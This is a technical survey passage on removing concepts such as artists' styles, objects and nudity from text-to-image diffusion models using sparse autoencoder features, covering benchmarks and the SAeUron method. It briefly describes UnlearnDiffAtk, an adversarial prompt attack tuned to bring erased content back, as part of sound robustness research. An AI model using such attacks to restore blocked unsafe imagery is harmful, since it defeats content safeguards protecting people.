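# Removing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models with sparse autoencoder features

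## Image generators, concept erasure and sparse autoencoders

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Concept erasure means changing such a model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, person, style (such as a living painter's) or kind of content (such as nudity). Most methods do this by training the model's weights further. Since 2025, researchers have also tried training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned features. They then suppress the features that belong to the unwanted concept while the model generates an image.

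### From a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion, the openly available family of image generators used in most erasure research, turns a text prompt such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" into a picture. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An image autoencoder (not a sparse one) first learns to compress pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to expand a latent back into a picture. Stable Diffusion generates images on this smaller grid, which saves a great deal of computation, and expands the result into pixels only once, at the end.

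A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector. The sampler, the procedure that runs the generation, fills a latent with random noise. The denoiser, the largest network in the system, takes the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The sampler removes some of that predicted noise and passes the result back to the denoiser, repeating this for a set number of rounds, called timesteps. The erasure experiments on Stable Diffusion typically use 50 or 100 timesteps, while SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL distilled to work in fewer steps, uses one to four.

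The denoiser learns its job from captioned images. The trainer compresses an image, adds noise $\epsilon$ of a known strength to get $z_t$, and penalises the network for the gap between the true noise and its prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the timestep, $y$ the caption and $\tau(y)$ its encoding.

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net. It shrinks the latent through a series of down-sampling blocks, passes it through a bottleneck and enlarges it again through up-sampling blocks. Between blocks, the data are a feature map, a grid with one activation vector at each position. Each position is called a patch and corresponds to a region of the final image. Some blocks contain cross-attention, which brings in information from the text. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count 11 of these blocks in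 SDXL Turbo and name them by location, so down.2.1 is on the down-sampling path and up.0.1 is on the up-sampling path.

Inside a cross-attention layer, each patch produces a query vector $Q$ and each token of the prompt produces a key vector $K$ and a value vector $V$. The layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is here the length of a query. In words, a patch compares its query with every token's key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes in the weighted mix of values. A patch where the dog's head is forming may give most of its weight to "dog", and a patch of sky may give more to "Van Gogh".

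Image generators usually strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they delete the prompt from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without any. At every timestep of generation the network runs twice, and the sampler uses a combination of the two predictions:

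$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

With $w = 0$, this is the prediction with the prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the prediction further in the direction the prompt moved it, so the images match the prompt more closely and vary less. Editing the network's activations in one of the two runs has a different effect from editing them in both, because the formula subtracts one run's prediction from the other's.

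### Erasing a concept

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as changing a trained model so that a named concept, such as Van Gogh's style, no longer appears when a prompt asks for it. The clean solution would be to filter the training images and retrain from scratch, but Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, dismiss this as costly and impractical at the size of today's datasets. Every method below starts from a trained model instead. The method must also preserve the model's ability to generate other concepts, such as cats or Monet's style.

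Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, is the usual point of comparison. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, on a loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t))\big)\big\|^2$$

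where $x_t$ is the noisy latent and $c$ is now the name of the concept. The difference multiplied by $\eta$ is the direction in which that name moves the frozen model's prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds this difference to strengthen a prompt; ESD subtracts it and trains the result into the weights. Afterwards the words "Van Gogh" push the image away from Van Gogh. The method needs no pictures, only the name.

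ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits styles, which appear only when the prompt names them. ESD-u is for content such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it. *FlowErase-RL* says ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention, but *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) says it trains all parameters.

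Seven other erasers appear in the comparisons.

- Concept ablation (CA) fine-tunes the model until its prediction for the erased concept matches its prediction for an "anchor". The anchor is commonly something broader, such as "a painting" for "a Van Gogh painting". According to *All but One* (2023), the effect leaks to nearby concepts.
- Unified concept editing (UCE) involves no training loop. As *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, it solves directly for new cross-attention weights that send the erased concept to a chosen substitute and hold a list of other concepts where they were.
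- SalUn finds the weights with the most influence on the concept and updates only those. It trains the model to answer the concept's prompt with some other concept picked at random.
- EraseDiff (EDiff) treats erasure as a two-level optimisation, with one training objective nested inside another.
- Scissorhands (SHS) re-initialises the weights to which the concept is most sensitive, which damages the model, and then repairs the damage with further training.
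- MACE, short for mass concept erasure, aims at removing many concepts together. It combines a direct edit of the cross-attention weights with small trained add-on modules.
- AdvUnlearn (AdvUn in some tables) extends ESD with adversarial training, so that the model meets hostile prompts while it is still learning to forget. It also penalises changes on a set of concepts to keep. Its developers found it most robust when they applied it to the text encoder and left the U-Net as it was.

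All eight methods edit the model's weights, and it is hard to tell from the result what changed. Editing activations instead of weights requires knowing which part of an activation represents the concept.

### Why single neurons will not do

Removing a concept by turning down a single neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation vector, can also affect other concepts. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to dogs, brick walls and printed lettering, turning it down to remove dogs will also disturb walls and signs.

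A common explanation is superposition. A network can represent concepts as directions in activation space, each usually spread across many neurons, which lets it represent many more concepts than it has neurons. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that $d$ dimensions can hold at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are at most $\varepsilon$. For the 1,280-dimensional Stable Diffusion blocks that Cywiński and Deja work with, the formula gives about 1.8 million directions at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

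The drawback is interference, because every active concept adds a small false signal to the others. A network can still work if few concepts are active at once, and a single patch of an image seldom shows many things. So the useful targets for editing are probably directions in activation space, with only a few active at a time, and nobody knows in advance which directions they are.

### The sparse autoencoder

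An SAE learns such directions from examples. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked out the version that most image research has adopted, although they built theirs for language models. Let $x$ be the activation vector of one patch, with $d$ numbers in it, and let $n$ be the number of features, which is normally several times larger than $d$. Then

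$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$
$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$
$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with $n$ rows, which gives one score per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, producing the feature activations $z$. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by that feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed direction with $d$ numbers, and adds the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make the sum $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

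With $k = 3$, the SAE might reconstruct a patch on the dog's head as the offset plus 4.1 times an "ear" direction, 2.6 times a "fur" direction and 0.9 times a "thick brushstroke" direction. The SAE is trained without labels, and people name its features afterwards by interpreting the images that activate them. Because the reconstruction is a sum, a feature can be removed by dropping its term, which makes the SAE attractive for erasure.

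Instead of TopK, earlier SAEs used a ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty on the total size of the activations to keep most of them at zero. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty shrinks every activation, including those that should be large, and that its strength needs tuning, whereas $k$ directly sets the number of active features. BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ vectors, so a detailed image patch can use more than $k$ features and a blank one fewer.

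The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. Cywiński and Deja use 16, which turns 1,280 dimensions into 20,480 features. Surkov and colleagues use 4 for their main SAEs, which gives 5,120 features.

Large SAEs have a habit of wasting their capacity. A feature whose score never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss gives it no gradient, and without a gradient it has no way back. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead once it has stayed at zero for 10 million training tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of features die. They start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they add an auxiliary loss. For each input it picks the highest-scoring dead features and makes them reconstruct what the live ones missed, the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

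$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the dead features' attempt and $\alpha$ is small, usually 1/32. This restores a gradient to the dead features and, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) puts it, "brings them back into use". In the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead at the end. Surkov and colleagues write the extra term slightly differently, with the dead features rebuilding $x$ itself, and report no dead features at all.

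Explained variance measures how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so a ratio of 0.2 means the SAE explains 80% of the variance. It doesn't measure whether the features are useful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features and $k = 1$, which could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each one, without revealing any structure.

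### How researchers score an eraser

Most of the comparisons rest on UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. They collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object (dogs, towers, sandwiches, the sea) and used an online image editor to redraw every photograph in 60 styles, so every image has both an object label and a style label. Fifty of the styles are used for evaluation and ten are held in reserve. They used these images to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that each eraser then has to edit, and two image classifiers used to judge the results, one for objects and one for styles. An advantage of the artificial styles is that the style classifier recognises them in generated images 98% of the time, while a similar test with real artists' styles from the WikiArt collection reached 56.7% at best.

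Three scores come from the classifiers. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted with the erased concept that the classifier no longer labels as that concept. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images of other concepts of the same kind that the classifier still labels correctly. If the erased concept is the Van Gogh style, IRA covers the other styles, and cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same measure for objects.

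UA alone can rank an eraser that ruins the model above one that mostly works. Suppose two erasers are meant to remove dogs. The first damages the model so badly that it returns grey static for every prompt, and the object classifier, which has to choose one of its 20 labels, always labels the static "Sea". No image is classified as a dog, so UA is 100%. With the second eraser, the model produces a lawn with no dog for 90 out of 100 dog prompts and a dog for the other ten, so UA is 90%. The retain scores show the damage done by the first eraser. Of the 19 other objects, only sea is classified correctly, so IRA is about 5%, and if the style classifier also gives every image the same label, CRA is 2%.

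Zhang and colleagues checked which classes images fell into after an object was erased. Images from ESD were mostly classified as "Sea" or "Trees", because they showed no clear object and looked vaguely like waves or foliage. For the same reason, ESD scored rather low when the sea was the concept to be erased.

The three scores together don't measure whether an eraser preserves the other things in a prompt that mentions the target. If an eraser returned static only for prompts with a dog in them, a user who asked for a dog beside a lake would get no lake. The eraser would still get a perfect score on UA and lose nothing on IRA or CRA, which use prompts unrelated to the target.

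Two further measures concern image quality. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses a standard vision network to compare the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of reference images; lower is better. Because FID is calculated over whole sets, damage confined to one concept can have little effect on the score. FID also depends on the reference images, so a value from UnlearnCanvas can't be compared with one from ordinary photographs. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how well an image fits its caption; higher is better.

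The standard test for nudity is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. Researchers run every prompt through the edited model and count exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic detector. Cywiński and Deja, like others before them, discard detections with a confidence below 0.6. The main reported score is the total number of detections, rather than images, across eight categories. All categories have equal weight, so a bare foot counts as much as genitalia. Zhang and colleagues also object that I2P has no ground truth for what counts as safe. To check that the model can still draw everything else, Cywiński and Deja compute FID and CLIPScore on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

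Unlike these tests, UnlearnDiffAtk uses prompts tuned against the eraser. In the setting that both Zhang and colleagues and Cywiński and Deja use, the attack adds five tokens to the start of a prompt and adjusts them over 40 rounds of optimisation to bring the erased concept back. It runs separately against each edited model, so the prompts are tailored to that model's weaknesses. Papers report either the UA under attack or the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that make the model show the concept again.

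## Choosing which activations to decompose, with evidence from SDXL Turbo

A denoiser produces activations in many places, and an SAE can only learn features present in the activations it is trained on. If those activations mainly represent colour, the SAE may reconstruct them accurately and still have no feature for dogs. Surkov and colleagues examined this in SDXL Turbo in *One-Step is Enough*, first posted in October 2024 as *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. They wanted to understand and edit images rather than erase concepts, but they did test deleting an object, which was the only kind of edit at which SAE features did not beat simpler methods.

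### What the SAEs learned from

SDXL Turbo can produce an image in a single timestep, so the researchers could study one pass through the denoiser without tracking changes over time. Each of its 11 cross-attention blocks is a stack of transformer layers, which exchange information between patches, read the encoded prompt and process each patch on its own. The block then adds its result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from one block to the next. For the patch in row $i$ and column $j$, the SAE's input is the amount the block adds:

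$$x_{ij} = h^{\text{out}}_{ij} - h^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

Here $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ are the residual stream before and after the block. This update contains only what the block added, whereas the residual stream also contains what earlier blocks added.

To choose which blocks to train SAEs on, Surkov and colleagues switched off one block's update at a time, generated images for five prompts and checked what changed. Four blocks in the middle of the network had a relatively large effect: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. They trained the SAEs for these blocks using 1.5 million captions from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written descriptions of web images. The feature maps have 16 × 16 patches, so each block produces 256 vectors per image and 384 million over the full set.

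With 5,120 features and $k = 10$, the SAEs explain between 59% (mid.0) and 74% (down.2.1) of the variance. At $k = 20$, they explain 67% to 79%. The explained variance keeps rising up to $k = 160$, which the researchers used for their editing benchmark, but most of their pictures of individual features come from the SAEs with $k = 10$. An SAE that uses 160 active features to reconstruct a 1,280-dimensional activation is much less sparse, so its features may be harder to interpret than the ones in the pictures.

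### Adding and subtracting a feature

To edit an image, the researchers add a multiple of a feature's decoder direction $f$ to the block's update at chosen patches:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij} f$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the patches to edit and 0 elsewhere. The strength $\alpha$ adds the feature when positive and subtracts it when negative. For example, with a "tiger texture" feature from up.0.1 and a mask over all of a cat except its ears, the denoiser draws a cat with a tiger's markings.

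This edit leaves the rest of the update unchanged. The alternative is to encode the update with the SAE, change one feature activation and pass on the decoded result, but this loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Surkov and colleagues measured that loss by replacing the update of down.2.1 with its reconstruction at $k = 10$, without editing any feature. The resulting images differed from the originals by 0.26 on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is zero for identical images.

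SDXL Turbo normally runs without classifier-free guidance, so a feature only has to be added in a single pass at each step. The full SDXL model uses guidance, which combines a pass with the prompt and a pass without it. Adding the tiger feature in both passes produced no tiger texture, even at twice the strength that worked otherwise. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt produced the texture, and also subtracting it in the pass without the prompt worked best.

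The guidance formula explains why. Suppose that adding the feature shifts the predicted noise by about $\delta$ in either pass. Guidance weights the two predictions by $1 + w$ and $-w$, so the combined prediction shifts by

$$(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta \quad \text{(added in both passes)}$$
$$(1+w)\delta \quad \text{(added with the prompt only)}$$
$$(1+w)\delta + w\delta = (1+2w)\delta \quad \text{(opposite signs)}$$

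At $w = 7.5$ these come to $\delta$, $8.5\delta$ and $16\delta$. The real network is not linear, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they show how a feature can seem ineffective when most of its effect has cancelled out. To suppress a concept, one instead subtracts the feature in the pass with the prompt and adds it in the other.

The SAEs were trained on one-step images, but without further training they also kept a high explained variance in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and across the 20 or so steps of the full SDXL, which is a different model. After the first few steps, the set of active features changed little from one step to the next. This saves compute, because an SAE can be trained on quickly generated one-step images and then used on a slower, better generator.

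### What each block contributes

Surkov and colleagues describe down.2.1 as the composition block, up.0.0 as the detail block and up.0.1 as the style block. SDXL users already called down.2.1 "composition" and up.0.1 "style". The table lists the researchers' impressions alongside two of their measurements. Specificity is the average CLIP similarity between ten images that strongly activate the same feature. For comparison, the average similarity is 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images made from the same prompt. The last column shows how much pixel values changed, on a scale up to 765, when the researchers subtracted ten times a feature's activation.

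| Block | Effect of switching off its update | Specificity of SAE features | Specificity of neurons | Pixel change inside / outside the feature's active area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Changes object sizes, orientations and framing | 0.76 | 0.65 | 148 / 116 |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69 / 32 |
| up.0.0 | Removes local details, keeps the composition | 0.74 | 0.67 | 105 / 38 |
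| up.0.1 | Removes most colours and textures | 0.73 | 0.66 | 125 / 27 |

(The original caption gives the last two figures in the opposite order, but the accompanying text makes clear that the larger changes are inside.)

SAE features are more specific than neurons in all four blocks, though only slightly in mid.0. The pixel changes fit the blocks' proposed roles. Subtracting a down.2.1 feature changes the whole image almost evenly, as expected if that block arranges the scene, while subtracting an up.0.1 feature mostly changes the area where the feature was active. This is a reason to erase concepts in the later blocks, where damage is less likely to spread to the rest of the image.

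Individual features illustrate the division. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, captioned features of down.2.1 with phrases such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Indoor plants and greenery". Features of up.0.0 respond to jacket buttons, collars and the lower jaws of animals. When a feature of up.0.1 was switched on with an empty prompt, SDXL Turbo produced something like a sheet of texture.

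Erasure also depends on a feature's sensitivity, because suppressing a feature does nothing in an image where it is inactive. For each captioned feature of down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to the caption and checked whether the feature became active. It was active somewhere in the image 60% of the time, compared with 6% for random prompts, and was active in more than a tenth of the image 40% of the time. Some misses may come from poor captions or from images that did not match their prompts, but the result still suggests that a single feature often fails to capture a whole concept.

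### The RIEBench editing test

RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark) measures whether features can transfer a chosen change from one image to another. Each example has an original prompt, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes", and an edit prompt that changes one thing, in this case replacing "bunny" with "pig". The model generates an image from each prompt, starting from the same random noise, and a segmentation tool marks the bunny and the pig. The researchers then regenerate the bunny image while adding features from the pig and subtracting those of the bunny.

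They choose the features by comparing how active each one is in the two marked regions:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{edit}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{edit}}_{\rho'}} - \frac{s^{\text{orig}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{orig}}_{\rho'}}$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the average activation of feature $\rho$ inside the region. Dividing by the total turns it into a share, so if a "snout" feature supplies 5% of the activation on the pig and none on the bunny, its score is 0.05. The method adds the features with the highest scores and subtracts those with the lowest. A "fur" feature that is equally strong on both animals scores zero and is unchanged.

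RIEBench takes its prompts from nine categories of PIEBench, an earlier image-editing benchmark: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content (such as a calm face to a laughing one), pose, colour, material, background or style. The researchers reviewed the first 50 examples in each category and discarded those where an image lacked the relevant object or the segmentation was wrong. That left 296 examples, with between 20 and 47 per category, including 43 for deletion.

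The researchers scored each edit on its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt, which should go up, and its LPIPS distance from the original image, which should stay low because a good edit changes only what it is meant to change. They varied the number and strength of the features to get a curve for each method, so they could compare CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS distance.

They compared transferring SAE features with transferring individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200, and with plain activation steering, which adds the whole update from the pig's region and subtracts the whole update from the bunny's. In eight of the nine categories, the SAE features gave the higher CLIP similarity for a given amount of change. Plain steering was also very effective, and the SAE edits approached it as the number of transferred features grew. The SAE's main advantage is that it allows a smaller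 edit, by separating the parts of the update that matter from those that don't.

The features selected for edits to colour, material, background and style came mostly from up.0.1, and those for other edits came mostly from up.0.0. Few came from the composition block, down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because its features had strong effects when they edited images by hand. The two prompts in a RIEBench pair usually describe the same scene, so there may be little difference in composition for the score to measure.

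### Why deleting an object was harder

Deletion was the exception. In one example, the researchers tried to remove a laptop from an image of a lion in a suit sitting at a table. They compared the features inside the laptop's region with those in the rest of the image, then subtracted the laptop features and added background features within that region. The laptop reappeared elsewhere on the table. They call this a common failure but don't report how often it happened.

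Deletion differs from the other edits in two ways. To turn a bunny into a pig, the added features only need to be able to produce a pig. Deleting a laptop requires stopping every other part of the network from producing one, even though the prompt still includes the laptop and feeds into every cross-attention block at every timestep. The mask is also fixed in advance over the laptop's position in the original image, so the model can still draw one a few patches away.

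Erasure is this same task under harder conditions. An erasure method has no segmented image to work from, it has to succeed for any prompt a user writes, and a laptop in the wrong place still counts as a failure. Its one advantage over the RIEBench edit is that it can act on every patch where the feature becomes active, instead of on a fixed region, and so follow the object if it moves. This works only if the feature is active wherever the object is and its direction carries enough of the object to remove it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tested the up.0.1 features, among others, as object erasers and concluded that such features are better at detecting objects than at removing them.

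### How features emerge during denoising

Researchers cannot use a one-step model to study when a concept takes shape during generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 timesteps. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of generation, for three blocks near the bottleneck and for each of the two guidance passes.

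The researchers first tested whether features reveal the layout of the finished image. An automatic labelling system recorded which objects each feature tended to coincide with. They then used the active features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. They scored each prediction by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and actual regions divided by their combined area. The score was already about 0.26 at the first timestep, when the model's output is still unrecognisable, and had mostly levelled off by the middle of the process.

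They then edited the bottleneck block at different stages. In one test, they tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the image, with 25% expected by chance. In another, they pushed the whole image towards a cartoon, a beach scene or a painting, and counted an edit as successful if CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS change from style edits |
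|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

(The paper's running text swaps the early and late style figures; the table follows its results for the individual concepts.)

The criterion for style is lenient, and the LPIPS column helps to interpret it. Early style edits changed the image drastically without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed little beyond fine texture. This implies that erasing an object requires suppressing it from the start, before its position is settled, whereas a style can probably be removed later with less disturbance to the image. Surkov and colleagues likewise found, when they limited their edits to parts of the SDXL process, that up.0.1 features begin to take effect later than down.2.1 features.

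Tinaz and colleagues also found two obstacles to erasing a concept by editing a single block. First, moving an object took ten times the edit strength they used in the middle of the process. They suspect that information bypasses the edited bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections, which carry activations straight from the down-sampling path to the up-sampling path, and through the guidance pass without the prompt. Second, several features often respond to the same region, such as a bowl of food, so the others may still produce the object after one is removed.

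Their results on specialisation are less clear-cut than those from SDXL Turbo. They could predict the layout from any of the three blocks and saw no strong specialisation among them for composition. This is compatible with the SDXL Turbo results, because a block can contain information about the layout without determining it. Only an edit can show whether a block determines the layout, which is a reason not to choose a block just because its features are easy to read.

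### Generators built from transformers

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, a stack of similar layers with no down-sampling or up-sampling path to guide the choice of activations. Of these models, SAE researchers have studied FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters, the most. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on the update from its layer 18, which had larger activations than other layers and a strong effect in their exploratory tests. Adding the SAE's features to the outputs of layer 18 and every later layer changed images as intended.

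Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) also concentrated on layer 18 in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, but they trained their SAE on the residual stream itself. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss that usually prevents this. This happened because a few dozen directions held most of the variance, and the SAE used its live features almost entirely on those. The SAE still explained over 60% of the variance, so explained variance is a poor guide to the number of useful features. Rescaling the data so that every direction had equal variance reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

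The repaired SAEs' features were easier to interpret than the network's neurons in a test where a vision-language model described each feature and then checked the description against further images. The features were more limited as controls for image generation. An anime feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Adding a feature at all seven timesteps caused visible artifacts, so Shabalin and colleagues edited only the first five. Subtracting features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and needed much more elaborate prompts. Tinaz and colleagues had expected transformers to solve the problem of skip connections, but these results suggest that removing those connections is not enough to make deletion easy.

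In *D-Scope*, a broader comparison, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step transformer generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of SAE and the data preprocessing. Some SAEs reconstructed activations very accurately while using only a small part of their features. Suppressing a concept requires a feature that is in use, so explained variance alone is a poor basis for choosing between layers.

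Xu and colleagues also select features differently from RIEBench, which needs a finished image of the desired result. They average the embeddings of the 64 image patches that activate a feature most strongly and compare the result with the embedding of a phrase such as "red dress". They leave out features that are active in fewer than 64 images, because there is too little evidence of what those features represent. On 1,000 editing tasks, a single feature selected this way achieved up to 86% of the improvement obtained by a method that used activations from the desired image. That figure uses the best strength for each task, chosen afterwards. In one of their examples, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to red and nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

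Each of these SAEs describes a single layer, so none shows how a concept passes from one layer to another. *DifFRACT* (2026) addresses this with transcoders, which use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. On FLUX.1 [schnell], transcoders matched SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and researchers can use them to trace how one feature contributes to another. This could reveal how a concept returns after an eraser suppresses it.

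### Picking a block in practice

The best block also depends on how narrow the concept is. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained SAEs at several depths of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked whether the images that most activated a feature belonged to the same class. For cat and dog breeds, the images matched most consistently at the second up-sampling stage. For ImageNet and the broader categories of Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships, they matched most consistently at the bottleneck. Features from the third up-sampling stage mostly captured texture.

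Simple classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained on the same activations supported the result for breeds. They identified 89% of the pets correctly from the second up-sampling stage and 70% from the bottleneck. In a transformer generator, the best results came from block 14, in the middle of the network. An eraser meant to remove Samoyeds but keep other dogs would therefore probably work better at a different depth from one meant to remove all dogs. However, Kim and colleagues did not test whether editing these activations changes the image.

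Cywiński and Deja chose the blocks for their eraser by replacing Stable Diffusion's cross-attention blocks, one at a time, with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They looked for the block whose removal most damaged the objects or the style in the images. Surkov and colleagues performed the same operation in SDXL Turbo when they set a block's update to zero. This test needs no SAE, so it can rule out most blocks before anyone collects activations and trains one.

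The test led them to up.1.1 for objects and up.1.2 for styles, both in the up-sampling stage where Kim and colleagues found their purest breed features. It cannot show whether an SAE will separate one object from another at up.1.1, because replacing a block with the identity function removes everything the block contributes. The evidence is also stronger for up.1.2, since the original style almost completely disappeared without it. Removing up.1.1 degraded the objects more than removing any other block did, but they were still visible, so other parts of the network must also help to draw them. An eraser that edits only up.1.1 has to compensate for those other parts, for example by pushing the block's activations away from the object instead of just removing the object's features.

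## Training an autoencoder on the denoiser and suppressing a concept's features

Cywiński and Deja presented SAeUron at ICML 2025. It erases concepts by placing a trained SAE after block up.1.1 or up.1.2. At every timestep, the SAE splits each patch's activation vector into features, SAeUron changes the few that belong to the unwanted concept, and the next block receives the altered vector. The generator's weights don't change.

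Cywiński and Deja trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, which predates text-to-image diffusion models. Cao and Yang added a simple layer to a model so that its output became a sum of independent terms, and they could make the model forget something by blocking the corresponding terms. A denoiser's activations aren't already such a sum, but an SAE can approximate them as one.

### Collecting activations and training the SAE

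To get training data, Cywiński and Deja ran the UnlearnCanvas version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 81,600 prompts. They built the prompts from 80 one-sentence descriptions of each of the benchmark's 20 objects, using every sentence once without a style and once with each of the 50 style names at the end. Zhang and colleagues had used the same sentences to train the CA eraser. The benchmark's test prompts follow a different pattern ("An image of", then the object and the style), so the SAE did not train on the prompts used to test it.

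The SAE receives no labels, but the choice of prompts helps it considerably. Each object appears in 4,080 of the training images and each style in 1,600, and the images contain little else for the features to represent. By contrast, Surkov and colleagues' SAEs had to represent whatever appears in 1.5 million web captions.

Each image took 50 timesteps, and at every timestep each of the two blocks produced a feature map of 16 × 16 patches, with a vector of 1,280 numbers for each patch. If the researchers kept every vector, they had about a billion per block, or 2.7 terabytes at the 16-bit precision they used. They list storage among the method's limitations. Each vector is a separate training example, with no record of where in the image it came from.

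SAeUron's SAE is trained on a block's whole output, including what earlier blocks contributed, whereas Surkov and colleagues had trained theirs on the block's update. It also covers every timestep, whereas Kim and colleagues had trained a separate SAE for each timestep, and Tinaz and colleagues one for each of three stages. With a single SAE, each feature has the same decoder direction at every timestep, so a researcher can follow it through the whole process. The SAEs also worked when the benchmark's test procedure required 100 timesteps instead of 50.

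The researchers trained the autoencoder with the loss Gao and colleagues introduced, including the auxiliary term for dead features. They used BatchTopK with batches of 4,096 vectors and an average of 32 active features per vector.

| | up.1.1 (objects) | up.1.2 (styles) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Active features per patch ($k$) | 32 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 10 |
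| Unexplained variance | 0.181 | 0.198 |
| Dead features at the end | Some | None |
| Training time on one GPU | 27 h 40 min | 59 h 1 min |

An image uses 8,192 active features on average across its 256 patches. During training, BatchTopK assigns more of them to the middle, where the object usually is, and fewer to the background, although for some reason the corners also get a large share. $k$ is fixed when the SAE runs in the generator, so the allocation no longer varies this way.

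Cywiński and Deja released both trained SAEs, so other researchers can test the method without repeating the training.

### Scoring features for a concept

The next step is to find which of the 20,480 features belong to the concept. This is where labels come in. Let $D_c$ be a set of activations from images that contain the concept $c$, and $D_{\neg c}$ a set from images that don't. Let $\mu(i,t,D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at timestep $t$ over a set $D$. The score is

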